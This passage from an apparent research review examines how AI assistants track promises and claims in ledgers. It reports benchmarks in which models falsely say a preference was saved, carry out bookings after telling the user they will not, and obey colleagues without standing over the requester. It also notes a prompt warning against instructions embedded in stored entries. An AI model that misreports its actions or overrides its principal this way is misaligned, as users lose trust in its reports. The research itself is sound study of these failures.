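The message also has to be plain. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested how people respond when a model disputes a factual error. The replies averaged 46.7 lines, only two or three of which contained any disagreement. Among English and German speakers, only an explicit refutation reliably moved beliefs in the right direction, while Chinese speakers responded significantly only to a reply that mixed agreement with indirect disagreement. These replies corrected users' errors rather than the model's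 own, but a reader could also easily miss a brief mention of the new capacity in a long email about catering.

A useful notice would give the old figure, the new one and the advice that no longer holds. The agent must see the links to write one. Tether hides them, so its agent sees that a verdict is unsettled but not which failure unsettled it. The agent therefore knows to check again, but it can't explain the change to someone who has already acted on the old verdict.

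## Recording promises and who may cancel them

When the planner learns that the hall holds only 60 people, it can withdraw its earlier claim of 80 on its own. But it needs the user's agreement to drop its promise to book the hall, because the user may prefer to cut the guest list and keep the hall. A system like PACMI would mark the booking as historical without asking.

Whether an assertion is correct doesn't depend on what the speaker does next, but a speaker has to act to keep a promise. A promise also has a recipient, who may be relying on it and can release the speaker from it. Promises often take effect only after something else happens, such as the user setting a date.

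Munindar Singh (2008), in *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments*, calls assertions "dialectical" commitments and promises "practical" ones. The same words can express either. A stock quote, for example, may report a price or offer to sell at that price. If a caterer's assistant writes "dinner costs 30 a head", the software that writes its ledger has to classify this as a description of the price list or an offer the customer can hold the caterer to.

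### Debtor, creditor, condition and action

Munindar Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, had already described the structure of such promises among programs or people who deal with one another. A commitment links a debtor, who owes something, to a creditor, who is owed it. It exists within a group whose norms apply to both, and it names a condition that the debtor has to bring about. The 2008 paper adds the event that triggers the promise:

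> C(debtor, creditor, *r*, *u*)

This means that if *r* holds, the debtor will bring about *u*. In the party example, the debtor is the assistant and the creditor is the user. The trigger *r* is that the user has fixed the date, and *u* is that the assistant has booked the hall.

According to the retrospective *Commitments for MAS*, AI researchers at first resisted the idea of a commitment to another party, because their standard concept was an agent's commitment to its own plans. A commitment to another party suits a ledger better because it is public, like the contents of Hamblin's commitment store.

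The 1999 paper lists six operations on a commitment and gives each to particular parties:

| Operation | Who may perform it | Party example |
|---|---|---|
| Create | the debtor, typically | The assistant promises to book the hall. |
| Discharge | the debtor, by bringing about the condition | The assistant books it. |
| Cancel | the debtor, if the group's policy allows | The assistant backs out. |
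| Release | the creditor or the group | The user no longer wants the hall. |
| Delegate | the new debtor or the group | A colleague takes over the booking. |
| Assign | the creditor, if authorised, or the group | The user hands the party over to her sister. |

Cancelling and releasing both end a promise, but only cancelling can give the user grounds for complaint. *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* describes a life cycle in which a debtor who cancels a commitment before its trigger occurs merely terminates it, while cancelling after the trigger violates it. A ledger with a single "closed" status would not record this difference.

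Singh also holds that whether a commitment has been met depends on the state of the world, not on the debtor's opinion. Making the sky green and making it *appear* green to the creditor are different commitments. The planner's ledger should therefore mark the booking as done when the venue confirms it, not when the model reports it. If the user's sister books the hall first, the promise no longer serves a purpose, and the software should close it so that the planner doesn't book the hall again.

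Cristiano Castelfranchi held that a commitment exists only if the creditor wants the promised result and both parties know this. Singh considers that too strict, because someone who posts a letter offering a student a job is committed from that moment, even though the student hasn't read it. On this view, a ledger should record a promise as soon as the assistant makes it. The standing arrangements that Chen and colleagues studied differ because they let the assistant act in the user's name, so they need the user's agreement.

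Suppose a pharmacy promises to deliver medicine if a customer pays and shows a prescription. Singh notes that, for practical commitments, showing the prescription doesn't necessarily leave payment as the only missing condition without extra assumptions, because "and" requires both conditions to hold at the same time. Similarly, if the planner promised to book once the user had fixed a date and approved the price, and she reopens the date before approving the price, it shouldn't book. A ledger that ticked off each part as it happened would wrongly show the trigger as complete once she approved the price.

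### Cancellations in a shared channel

With only one user, it is usually clear who can release a promise. It is less clear in a group chat, where the user's brother might tell the planner not to bother with the hall. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* tests such situations in 1,440 scripted episodes in which the staff of a company share one assistant.

In a typical episode, Alice asks the assistant to book a room called Maple once an agenda is final, and the assistant agrees. Someone then tries to cancel the request. After one or twenty more steps, an automatic message says that the agenda is final, and the researchers check whether the assistant books the room. The episodes cover fifteen situations and eight tasks, and each task has three sets of names and wordings. The results come from 1,080 episodes on six of the tasks, because the researchers used the other two to tune the prompts.

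The right to release a promise is called "standing". Alice has it, and so does anyone she has named to decide for her or anyone company policy authorises. Her manager does not have it by default, despite outranking her. If a colleague reports that Alice has changed her mind, the assistant should ask Alice. Anyone may point out that Maple is closed on Friday, but the assistant should check this before dropping the promise.

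An assistant can therefore carry out a promise that someone entitled to cancel it has cancelled, or drop one because someone not entitled to cancel it said to. In each cell below, the first figure is the rate without a written policy on who may cancel, and the second is the rate with one.

| Model | Carried out a released promise | Dropped a promise after an invalid cancellation, without asking | Dropped a promise nobody had cancelled |
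|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 67% / 62% | 18% / 13% | 8% / 6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 53% / 43% | 19% / 5% | 8% / 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% / 25% | 61% / 56% | 64% / 67% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21% / 49% | 58% / 24% | 36% / 28% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 4% / 8% | 64% / 21% | 31% / 25% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% / 0% | 28% / 1% | 17% / 17% |

Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma mostly made the first error. In one transcript, the assistant accepts a cancellation, replying "Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday", but books the room a few turns later when the agenda is ready.

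The two models with the lowest rates in the first column dropped promises too readily. Without the policy, when a colleague directly cancelled a promise, Qwen3.8 27B dropped it in 89% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83%. The policy largely fixed this, but it did little to stop models from carrying out promises that had been released, and GPT-6 Luna did so more than twice as often with the policy. The policy requires the assistant to check with the requester before changing course, which may have made Luna less likely to drop any promise.

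The last column shows how much of the dropping was unrelated to the cancellation. Llama dropped promises about as often when nobody had cancelled them, so it was mostly forgetting them. GPT-6.1 Sol's 17% comes entirely from a flaw in one task, which required an announcement but didn't supply the text. Sol reasonably asked for the text, but the script included no reply.

Most models also obeyed a colleague who revived a promise that Alice had cancelled. In runs without a policy, five of the six models followed the colleague's instruction to go ahead 67% to 100% of the time, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so 8% of the time. Most of the five acted immediately, before the agenda was final, and so disregarded both Alice's cancellation and her original condition.

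Rank mattered most when a message was vague. Without a policy, GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise in 86% of runs after a hint from the manager and in 22% after a hint from a colleague. It checked a colleague's second-hand report with Alice in 89% of runs but never checked the manager's. It is debatable whether a manager may cancel an employee's request when no policy exists, so the researchers left the manager's own cancellations out of the error rates for those runs. But a manager's report about what Alice wants is only evidence, because a manager can be misinformed as easily as a colleague.

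### What the assistant needs to see

The researchers then left out the policy and gave the models correct information about the promise, taken from the script, to find out what was missing. One version followed every message with a record of the promise, the person it was owed to and any delegate. Another also included the promise's status, which changed to "released by Alice" when she cancelled it.

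| Model | Carried out a released promise: no record | With the creditor | With the creditor and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 67% | 63% | 24% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 53% | 74% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 47% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21% | 37% | 3% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 4% | 9% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Recording the creditor made the assistants less likely to drop a promise when the wrong person tried to cancel it. That error fell from 64% to 10% for Qwen3.8 27B and from 58% to 19% for GPT-6 Luna. But it also made Gemma, Llama and Luna carry out more promises that Alice or her delegate had released. Adding the promise's status to the record fixed this for Gemma and Luna, but not for Llama.

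The researchers conclude that information about ownership alone makes this error worse, but their prompts suggest a simpler explanation. The first record was still headed "Open commitment" after Alice had cancelled, so it gave the model false information about the status. The second record dropped the word "open" from the heading and added a correct status line. The comparison therefore shows that an outdated record does harm, but not that naming the creditor would do so by itself.

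Telling the models in one sentence that a promise belongs to the person who received it, and that only they or someone they name can release it, also cut the rate of invalid cancellations, from 64% to 37% for Qwen3.8 27B and from 28% to 7% for GPT-6.1 Sol. It made little difference to whether the smaller models carried out promises that had been released.

### A ledger the assistant keeps itself

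In practice, assistants don't receive a perfect record, so the researchers also had the models keep their own. The models used the two ledger tools mentioned in the first section, one for adding promises and one for updating their status. The researchers instructed the models to record every promise and every change, but did not specify who may release a promise. They left out GPT-6.1 Sol because it never carried out a released promise.

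| Model | Carried out a released promise: no ledger / ledger | Invalid cancellations recorded as releases: ledger / ledger and policy | Fully correct runs: policy / ledger / both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 67% / 6% | 67% / 46% | 44% / 33% / 48% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 53% / 4% | 84% / 14% | 59% / 35% / 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% / 24% | 85% / 68% | 35% / 27% / 40% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21% / 0% | 42% / 0% | 49% / 43% / 83% |
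| Qwen3.8 27B | 4% / 0% | 77% / 1% | 63% / 39% / 73% |

The ledger almost eliminated the first error in four of the five models. However, without the policy, the models recorded between 42% and 85% of invalid cancellations as releases, and then acted on those entries. Gemma's rate of giving in to invalid cancellations, after subtracting the promises it would have dropped anyway, rose from 11% to 55%, and Qwen3.5 9B's rose from 9% to 67%. Apart from Luna, the models were hardly more accurate with the ledger alone than with neither aid, because these new errors mostly offset the ones the ledger prevented.

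Correctly recording a release may not be enough to stop a model from carrying out the released promise. Llama recorded valid releases in 97% of runs but still carried out 24% of released promises.

Combining the ledger with the policy gave every model its best score in the table, but only GPT-6 Luna's improvement over the policy alone, from 49% to 83%, was clearly larger than chance would explain. The paper also reports that the combination matched or beat the best of the perfect records. The comparison is uneven because the models with perfect records had no policy to follow. For Gemma and Llama, even the policy alone scored slightly higher than the best perfect record.

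A model may also be able to keep track of promises without a ledger. When the researchers gave Qwen3.5 9B the policy and let it reason before acting, it scored 60%, compared with 48% when it had the policy and a ledger but did not reason first. Gemma scored 65% with reasoning and 67% with the ledger. The paper does not report a test of reasoning and a ledger together.

Each of these episodes is a single conversation of 10 or 29 steps, whereas an assistant working across sessions might have only the ledger entry as a record of its promise after a month. The researchers also wrote the first entry, so the models didn't have to notice that they had made a promise. Baldelli and colleagues' results with private notes suggest that models would miss some of their promises.

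The scripts also made some sensible behaviour look wrong, because only Alice could answer questions. When a colleague falsely claimed that a task was impossible, GPT-6.1 Sol often checked the claim, asked the colleague about it and waited for a reply that never came. The researchers counted this as dropping the promise. In a real office, the colleague would probably have answered. But real people are less clear than the scripts about whether they are cancelling something, so real cancellations may be harder to classify.

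### Promises that nothing can carry out

A ledger can record the right creditor and status for a promise that the assistant cannot keep. Tang and colleagues call such a promise an empty commitment and give three reasons for it. The assistant may have no tool for the action, as when it offers to email a seating plan but can't send email. It may not be running when the action is due. Or it may promise that someone else, such as the venue's manager, will act, but have no way to ask them.

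Even when the right tool exists, the assistant has to use it. If it promises to send a reminder on Friday, the reminder will be sent only if the model calls the scheduler. Tang and colleagues call a promise "anchored" if the model makes such a call in the same turn. Software can easily check this by comparing the reply with the tool calls in that turn.

They also gave their four small open-weight models various tools. The failures below include empty promises, false reports, and promises made without the necessary tool call.

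| Tools | Responses that failed |
|---|---|
| None | 45.9% |
| Clock, calculator and document search | 32.8% |
| The same, plus a scheduler | 14.8% |
| The same, plus tickets to a human team | 23.7% |
| The same, plus memory across sessions | 28.8% |

Memory helped least, which matters for ledgers because a ledger is a form of memory. Among promises to act without waiting for the user's next message, 59.5% still failed in the memory condition because the assistant would not be running at the right time. For example, recording that a planner will send a reminder on Friday doesn't start the planner that day.

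With the memory tool available, 10.4% of responses falsely stated that a preference had been saved when the model hadn't called the tool. Only about one request in six asked the assistant to remember something. If nearly all the false statements came in reply to those requests, more than half of those replies contained one.

Tang and colleagues compared three remedies. Telling the models when they would run cut failures by 20.9 percentage points for models without tools, but made no difference for models with a scheduler. Instructing them to call the right tool or decline cut failures by 40.6 points without tools and 4.4 with a scheduler, but with the scheduler, refusals of requests they could have served rose by 8.8 points. Checking each finished reply and having the model rewrite any that failed cut failures by 42.5 points without tools and 12.5 with a scheduler, and such refusals rose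 by only 0.8 points with the scheduler.

The rewriting step changes only the text, so it removes a false promise of a reminder but doesn't set the reminder. A ledger could instead reject the promise until the model had called the scheduler, and prompt the model to make that call. Tang and colleagues did not test this.

The failure rates are probably somewhat too high, because the automatic checker sometimes flagged replies that people considered honest. Even if all of those replies are counted as false alarms, the rate without tools is still at least 31.5%. The problem used to be rare in ordinary use. Chat logs from 2023 and 2024 contain an estimated 0.4 or so empty promises per 1,000 replies, since few users asked for anything to happen later. Such requests are expected to become more common as assistants take on reminders and follow-ups.

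### A follow-up ledger in use

OpenClaw, software for running AI agents through chat channels such as Discord, added a feature of this kind in version 2026.4.29, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). Users have to switch it on. OpenClaw's *Inferred commitments* explains that after a reply, a hidden model call checks the recent exchange for a reason to follow up. If it finds a strong one, the software stores the agent, the session, the channel, the period in which the follow-up is due and a short suggested message. A periodic process called the heartbeat later gives this entry to the model, which can send one message or dismiss the entry.

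The heartbeat handles promises that fall due when the assistant isn't running. By default, it delivers at most three follow-ups per agent session in a rolling day. Requests for an exact time, such as a reminder at 3 pm, go to a separate scheduler.

OpenClaw's "commitments" are often not promises. If a user mentions an interview tomorrow, the software may store a plan to ask how it went, though nobody has promised to ask. Other entries record promises, such as an agent's statement that it will follow up when something changes. But the model has no tools when it handles a due entry, so it can remind a user about a hall booking but can't make the booking. This is a sensible precaution, because the entry comes from conversation text that could contain hostile instructions. The prompt also warns the model not to follow instructions in the entry's metadata.

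According to OpenClaw's command reference, an entry can be pending, sent, dismissed, snoozed or expired. "Sent" means that a message went out, not that the promise was kept. "Dismissed" could mean either that the user no longer wants the follow-up or that the model decided against it. The documentation doesn't describe a field for the creditor or a rule about who may release an entry. The channel can identify the creditor in a private chat, but not in a group.

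### The fields of a promise entry

The planner's entry in the first section held the text of the promise, what it rested on and a status of "open". That is too little for a group chat or a booking months away. A fuller entry might look like this:

| Field | The planner's entry | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Debtor | the assistant | Two assistants both book, or neither does. |
| Creditor | the user | The assistant obeys whoever spoke last. |
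| Others who may release it | the user's sister, named on 3 May | The assistant ignores a valid cancellation. |
| Trigger | the date is fixed and still stands | The assistant books too early. |
| Action | the venue has confirmed a booking | The assistant counts its own report as success. |
| Time limit | before the venue's offer expires | The promise stays open after it has become useless. |
| Means | the booking tool, in the session when the user gives the date | Nothing carries out the promise. |
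| Grounds | the hall suits 70 guests | The assistant books an unsuitable hall. |
| Status | open, on hold, released, cancelled, done or expired | The assistant carries out a released promise. |
| Last change | who made it, and in which message | Nobody can check whether a release was valid. |

The grounds connect the promise to the rest of the ledger. When the capacity falls to 60, the software can put the booking on hold and have the planner ask the user, who decides whether to release the promise.

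The ledger tool in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* had a field for the person who caused a change, but the model filled it in and nothing checked it. Ordinary code could take the sender's identity from the chat software and reject a release by anyone other than the creditor or a named delegate. The model would still have to recognise a cancellation and work out which promise it concerned. But if every status change had to pass through the code, the model could no longer record the brother's "don't bother" as the user's decision.

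## How errors persist in a record the model writes and rereads

It is harder to stop an assistant from confirming its own mistakes than to stop the user's brother from cancelling the hall booking, which ordinary code can do. Suppose the ledger gives the hall's capacity as 80 when it is 60. The user asks how many people the hall holds, the assistant finds the entry and answers 80, and the software stores that answer as a new entry. The next time someone asks, the assistant finds two entries that agree, so the error seems better supported even though nobody has checked the venue's page.

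### A store filled with a model's own answers

In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a very simple form of this loop. (They are a different group from the one that built the grounding ledger.) In their main experiment, the store starts with ten entries about one invented fact, such as a company's revenue. Nine of them give a false figure that differs from the true one by a single digit. The software never deletes entries. At each of 150 steps, it draws eight at random, a model uses them to answer a question about the fact, and the software adds the answer to the store.

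Each answer shifts the false share of the store, and the shifts get smaller as the store grows:

> expected change = (chance of a false answer − false share) ÷ (number of entries + 1)

On average, the share of false entries in the store rises only while the chance of a false answer is higher than that share. The share can never reach 100%, because the one true entry is never removed. Even after 150 false answers, 159 of the 160 entries, or 99.4%, are false.

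The models differ in how readily they repeat the false figure as it appears in more of the eight entries. The table shows three of the five small open models in the experiment, each tested on 44 invented facts. The last row gives the share of runs that ended with more than half the store false.

| False entries among the eight | Gemma 3 27B | Phi-4 | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 11% | 42% |
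| 4 | 3% | 21% | 54% |
| 5 | 4% | 31% | 68% |
| 6 | 10% | 52% | 88% |
| 7 | 93% | 91% | 90% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Runs that ended mostly false | 68% | 73% | 100% |

These copying rates account for most of the result. Chen and colleagues replaced each of the five models with a simple program that copied at the same rates. With each program, the share of runs that ended with a mostly false record was within 9 percentage points of the share for the model it replaced.

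### A run that starts with ten entries

Suppose the planner's ledger has nine entries of 80 and one of 60, and the assistant copies at Gemma's rates. Eight entries drawn at random from ten include the true one 80% of the time. The chance of a false answer is therefore 0.8 × 0.93 + 0.2 × 1.00, or 94%. The same calculation shows how that chance changes after the first few answers:

| Answers so far | False entries | Chance that the next answer is false |
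|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 10 | 94% |
| One false | 10 of 11 | 95% |
| Ten false | 19 of 20 | 97% |
| One true | 9 of 11 | 51% |
| Two true | 9 of 12 | 28% |
| Three true | 9 of 13 | 17% |

One correct answer at the start nearly halves the chance of another error, because Gemma usually gives the true figure once two of the eight entries contain it. False answers act more gradually, by making a draw less likely to include the true entry.

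Two of Gemma's real runs ended very differently, although in both, seven of the first eight entries drawn were false. In one run, Gemma's first answer gave the true figure, as did 148 of its 150 answers overall, and 7% of the entries in the store were false at the end. In the other, it gave the false figure first and never gave the true one. The two runs concerned different invented facts, so the difference may not be due to chance alone.

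### Mostly true or mostly false

Across all five models and 44 facts, 173 of 220 runs ended with more than half the store false, and 39 ended with less than 31% false. The other eight ended in between. The average was 79% false, but only 8% of runs finished within ten points of that. A developer who tracked the average error across many users' ledgers could therefore misjudge how much of any one user's ledger is false.

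Gemma also ended with a mostly false store in 10 of 20 runs that began with one false entry in ten instead of nine. The copying rates above can't explain this, since they imply a false answer only about 2% of the time at the start of such a run. This is probably because the rates are averages over facts that differ a lot. In another set of runs, on nine facts, all five models ended with mostly false stores on four of the facts and mostly true stores on the other five.

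In a store that is mostly true, the false share grows if the model copies a lone false entry with probability greater than one divided by the number of entries retrieved. Suppose a small share *f* of the entries is false and the model retrieves eight at a time. A draw then includes a false entry about 8*f* of the time. If the model copies a lone false entry with probability *c*, it gives a false answer about 8*fc* of the time. The false share grows when 8*fc* is greater than *f*, or when *c* is greater than 1/8.

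Chen and colleagues tested this on 36 real places and their capitals, using another real capital as the false answer. The threshold correctly predicted whether errors would increase or decrease in 353 of 360 runs. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the copying rates came from the same runs as the outcomes. Also, only 10% of the stored answers were false at the start, and that share fell in most runs, so a rule that always predicted improvement would have done well too.

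Errors were much less likely to persist with real facts than with invented ones. About 5% of those 360 runs ended mostly false, and about 17% did when the stores began 90% false. The models had already learned many of the capitals in training, which helped them avoid repeating false entries. When all eight entries were false, they repeated the error 71% of the time for the capitals they had learned least well and 41% for those they had learned best, compared with 100% for invented facts. But a model can't learn the capacity of a local hall from its training, so the results for invented facts may be a better guide to how errors persist in much of an assistant's ledger.

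Larger models did no better on invented facts. Of 40 runs that began 90% false, 85% ended mostly false, including all 20 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14 of the 20 with GPT-4o. Both models are now well behind the best available, but it isn't clear that a better model would avoid this. If nine out of ten entries give the same figure and the reader knows nothing else, it is reasonable to accept that figure, but it is a mistake to then store the answer as if it were new evidence.

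### Admitting only answers that agree with the record

An obvious safeguard is to compare each answer with the record before storing it. Chen and colleagues tried a simple version, which stored an answer only if it matched the majority of the eight entries drawn from the record. When 10% of the entries were false at the start, this check either helped or made no difference for each of the five models.

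In stores that began 90% false, the check made the outcome worse or no better for all five models. On seven new facts, three models had average false shares of 73%, 75% and 93% without the check. With it, all three ended at about 99.4%, almost exactly at the ceiling.

The ten-entry example shows why. Any eight of those entries include at least seven false ones, so the majority is always false, the check rejects every correct answer, and the store never gains a second true entry. The differences between the models disappear because even a model that often picks out the true figure can't add it to the record.

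This is a serious problem for commitment ledgers, since they mainly compare new statements with old ones. Consistency made BeliefBank's answers more accurate partly because people had vetted its rules, whereas this check relied only on the record. If a planner's ledger had several entries of 80, a check against it would reject the correct figure of 60 in the same way, and the user would see no contradiction in the assistant's answers.

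Published systems use richer checks, which also consider factors such as how recent a statement is and how confident the model is in it. Chen and colleagues didn't test those checks and warn against assuming that their result applies to them.

### Early corrections and source labels

In another experiment, the software replaced 15 of the 150 answers with the true figure. Only the timing varied.

| When the 15 corrections came | Runs that ended mostly false |
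|---|---|
| At the start | 20% |
| Spread evenly | 33% |
| At the end | 40% |
| No corrections | 47% |

Each row covers only 15 runs, and the 47% was low by chance, since the figure without corrections was 79% over the 220 runs described above. But later tests with more corrections and 220 runs per schedule also ended with the cleanest stores when the corrections came first.

Early corrections have more effect because the store is still small. Adding one true entry to a store of nine false entries and one true one lowers the false share from 90% to 82%. Adding one to a store with 158 false entries out of 159 lowers it from 99.4% to 98.8%. Adding fifteen corrections at the start, before the model has answered anything, leaves nine false entries out of 25, or 36%.

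Labelling each entry with its source was much less reliable. The labels reduced the harm in only two of the five models. In one model they cut the rate of copying from 80% to 22%, but in another they raised it from 31% to 58%. The labels were a poor guide because an entry's source had little to do with whether it was true. When the researchers scrambled the labels to make them uninformative, the outcome was closer to that of misleading labels than to the midpoint between misleading and accurate ones. A source field is therefore worth showing to a model only if some sources are more reliable than others.

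### Random and ranked search

The software in these experiments drew entries at random, whereas most ledgers would rank them by how well they match the question. With ranked search, the share of runs that ended mostly false fell from 53% to 3% for stores that began 10% false, and rose from 93% to 100% for stores that began 90% false.

Ranked search returned the same eight entries at every step, so the model's new answers hardly affected what it read next. The ranking could not favor correct entries over wrong ones, because the question matches "80" and "60" equally well. A ledger that starts out mostly right is probably safer than the random draws suggest, and one that starts out wrong will probably stay wrong.

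An advantage of random draws is that repeating them can produce a right answer that a single draw misses. With stores that were 90% false, four models gave the right answer 13% to 23% of the time from a single draw. Over eight draws, they gave it at least once for 63% to 75% of the facts. Software could repeat a lookup with different entries and treat disagreement between the answers as a sign that someone should check the venue's page.

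The store also can't mark an entry as superseded, so the only way to correct an error is to outnumber it with correct entries. A good ledger could mark every entry of 80 as superseded and so remove them all from the next search.

### Rules that return after deletion

Errors can also persist through an assistant's actions. Suppose the planner wrongly notes that the venue replies only to emails. The planner then never phones, and its log fills up with successful emails. If a model later draws lessons from the log, it may well write the same rule again, even if someone has deleted the original.

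*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this "error reproduction". Deleting a rule doesn't change the log of what the agent did while following it, or remove other rules that a model has already drawn from that log.

The experiment compared several kinds of memory on simulated household chores, online shopping and science tasks. Three open models practiced for ten rounds, and the table shows their average success on new tasks afterward.

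| What the agent kept | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Logs of past attempts | 53.5% |
| Rules and summaries drawn from the attempts | 49.0% |
| Both | 49.3% |
| Logs, with temporary guidance written for some tasks and then discarded | 59.9% |

The last design also learned which type of guidance to write for which task, which may explain part of its lead. A closer comparison changed only whether the software stored the guidance after use. Storing it lowered success in all four settings, by 3.3 to 28.0 percentage points. In the worst case, Llama 4 Scout's success on household chores fell from 54.7% to 26.7%, close to its 29.3% with no memory.

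These results are good evidence against keeping derived guidance in tasks like these, but they don't establish that error reproduction was the cause. The stored guidance may have suited old tasks better than new ones. Discarding the guidance also doesn't fully prevent errors from persisting. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, bad guidance still affects what the agent does, and those actions remain in the log.

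### Claims that survive rewriting

Some agents keep a single running summary and rewrite it after every step. In *KEEPER*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) describe a wrong claim that survived several rewrites even though the agent's observations contradicted it. The summary placed the agent in a bathroom and described a metal pot as containing an unknown substance. The next observation placed the agent in a kitchen and listed the pot as empty. When the agent rewrote the summary, it corrected the room but still described the pot as containing something.

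The claim about the pot remained through later rewrites, became vague, and then disappeared without anyone correcting it. The record of the room was corrected but later became wrong again.

Choi and colleagues call the persistence of such claims self-consistency bias. Their evidence is one run of a small model. They picked the run afterwards, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. They also tried four additions to the model's training. The best raised the average score on unfamiliar science tasks from 45.2 to 49.0, but they point out that a higher score doesn't show that fewer errors persisted.

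They also warn that a summary can contain fewer errors because it has dropped most of its history. A fair test would count both the correct and the false claims that survive. Separate ledger entries should make such a test easier, because software can follow each claim from one update to the next. Separate entries also avoid some of the risk, since a model can change the entry about the room without rewriting the one about the pot.

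### Remembered beliefs that override knowledge

A stored claim can also make a model wrong about something it would otherwise have got right. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this memory-induced sycophancy when the claim comes from the user's past conversations. The researchers asked models factual questions with and without a remembered remark that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a user's comment that they had learned at school that the Great Wall is visible from space with the naked eye.

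With the remark in the context, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%, and the share of its answers that agreed with the wrong claim rose from 24.3% to 52.3%. The 24.3% presumably reflects misconceptions the model already had, so the memory's effect is the 28-point increase.

The Great Wall remark is attributed to a school lesson, which fits Kwon's finding that naming a source beside a flat assertion seldom makes a model discount the assertion. But in that case the model can check the memory only against its own knowledge, because no document in the context settles the question. A planner with the venue's current page in its context might do better, although the metal pot case shows that a model doesn't always go by a written observation.

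Xiang and colleagues also test whether assistants use memories they should use, such as a user's current preferences. This matters because an assistant that ignored its memory entirely would never be misled by it, but would also fail to use information it needs, such as a guest list.

### Ways to break the loop

An outside check, like the staff directory in Kwon's test, is the most dependable remedy because it brings in information the record doesn't contain. Checks take time, though, and the results on timing suggest making them early. The planner should reread the venue's page when it first enters the capacity in the ledger, or at the latest before it draws a conclusion from that number. If the ledger allows entries to be superseded, a late check can still repair the record, but the user may have sent the invitations by then.

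Discarding derived material works well for anything the planner can rebuild. For example, the planner can compare the hall's capacity with the guest count whenever it needs to know whether 70 guests will fit, instead of relying on a stored answer. The ledger still needs to record any conclusion the assistant has told the user, but the planner should recheck whether it is true.

Doyle's rule against circular support suggests another remedy, which none of these studies tested. If the planner answers 80 because an entry gives that figure, the software can log the answer as a repetition of that entry and leave it out of later searches, so that repeated questions add no support for the figure.

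A memory that scores its entries needs the same rule. Under the formula in Belief Memory, three repetitions would raise an entry's score from 0.8 to 0.975 if each counted as evidence of strength 0.5. The planner would then treat a capacity as almost certain even though nobody had checked it since the first session.

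## Whether a consistent record shows a coherent model

A ledger can make a planner repeat the figure of 80 in every session without changing the model, so the planner's answers to questions the ledger doesn't cover may vary between sessions as much as before. A user who has seen the planner give consistent answers for months gets no warning of this, and neither does an evaluator who tested it mainly on questions the ledger does cover.

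A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. Suppose an assistant gives the same answer in two sessions 100% of the time when a ledger entry covers the question, and 60% of the time otherwise. If entries cover 90% of the questions in an evaluation, the assistant agrees with itself 96% of the time (0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 60%). If entries cover only 30% of what a user later asks, the same assistant agrees with itself 72% of the time.

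The objection to ledgers is therefore about prediction, since people may judge the assistant by the 96% and then rely on it where the 60% applies. The recorded answers may still be good, and looking them up is not dishonest. Large variation can also occur without a visible contradiction, as when GPT-4o changed its secret target in every one of Luo and colleagues' number games. How often users misjudge the assistant in this way remains an open question, because experiments on ledgers have mostly measured the systems rather than what people expect of them.

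### Otto's notebook

One reply is that the model and its ledger should be judged together. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the question of the unit of analysis, and points out that a capacity missing from a model on its own may appear in the system built around it. In one of its examples, adding steps for reasoning and verification turned failed coordination in the card game Hanabi into reasonable play.

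The philosophical case for this reply comes from *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998). Clark and Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes in a notebook what other people would remember. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is healthy, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it, because the entry does for him what memory does for her. They also imagine Twin Otto, who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote 51st Street in his notebook by mistake. He walks to 51st Street, and they conclude that he believes the museum is there.

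On this view, an assistant with an entry of 80 believes the hall holds 80, and one with an entry of 60 believes it holds 60, even if both run the same model. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) similarly argues that a wide range of theories of belief would attribute beliefs to agents whose memories are text files of sentences about what they have observed and what they want.

Clark and Chalmers also expect performance to drop when someone takes the notebook away, as it would if someone removed part of a brain. So if the planner does badly without its ledger, that doesn't show its consistency was fake. This seems to answer the complaint that the consistency isn't really the assistant's own, but it doesn't answer the complaint about prediction. Otto's friends would also go wrong if they used his reliable trips to the museum to predict how well he would find a place he had never written down.

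Some philosophers, including Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, reject the argument. Adams and Aizawa hold that close contact between a mind and a tool, however fast or reliable, can't show that the tool is part of the mind. They also point out that mental arithmetic and arithmetic on paper work by different mechanisms. In *Memory in the Loop*, Khan and Lipizzi (2026) accept the first point and claim only that an outside store can fill the same role as the text in a model's context. That weaker claim is enough for judging a ledger, because a user wants to know what the assistant will do, not whether the ledger is part of its mind.

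### How far a ledger resembles the notebook

Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case convincing, though they regard the last as debatable:

- He rarely acts on a relevant matter without consulting the notebook.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically accepts what he finds there.
- He consciously accepted the information in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

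Whether a ledger has the first feature depends on whether the agent or ordinary code decides when to read it. Khan and Lipizzi gave agents a trip-planning task with five facts to remember and too little context to hold them. Four GPT-5-class models recalled none of the facts without a store, and 3.6 to 4.8 on average with one. The agents saved up to 17 items but read the store only once per run, and that read returned eight. Every fact they missed was in the store. In another experiment, ordinary code checked the store before each action, so the agent couldn't skip the lookup. According to Mainen's *The Library Theorem* (2026), an outside store extends a system's reasoning only if the system treats the store as authoritative and doesn't bypass it in favour of what the model learned in training.

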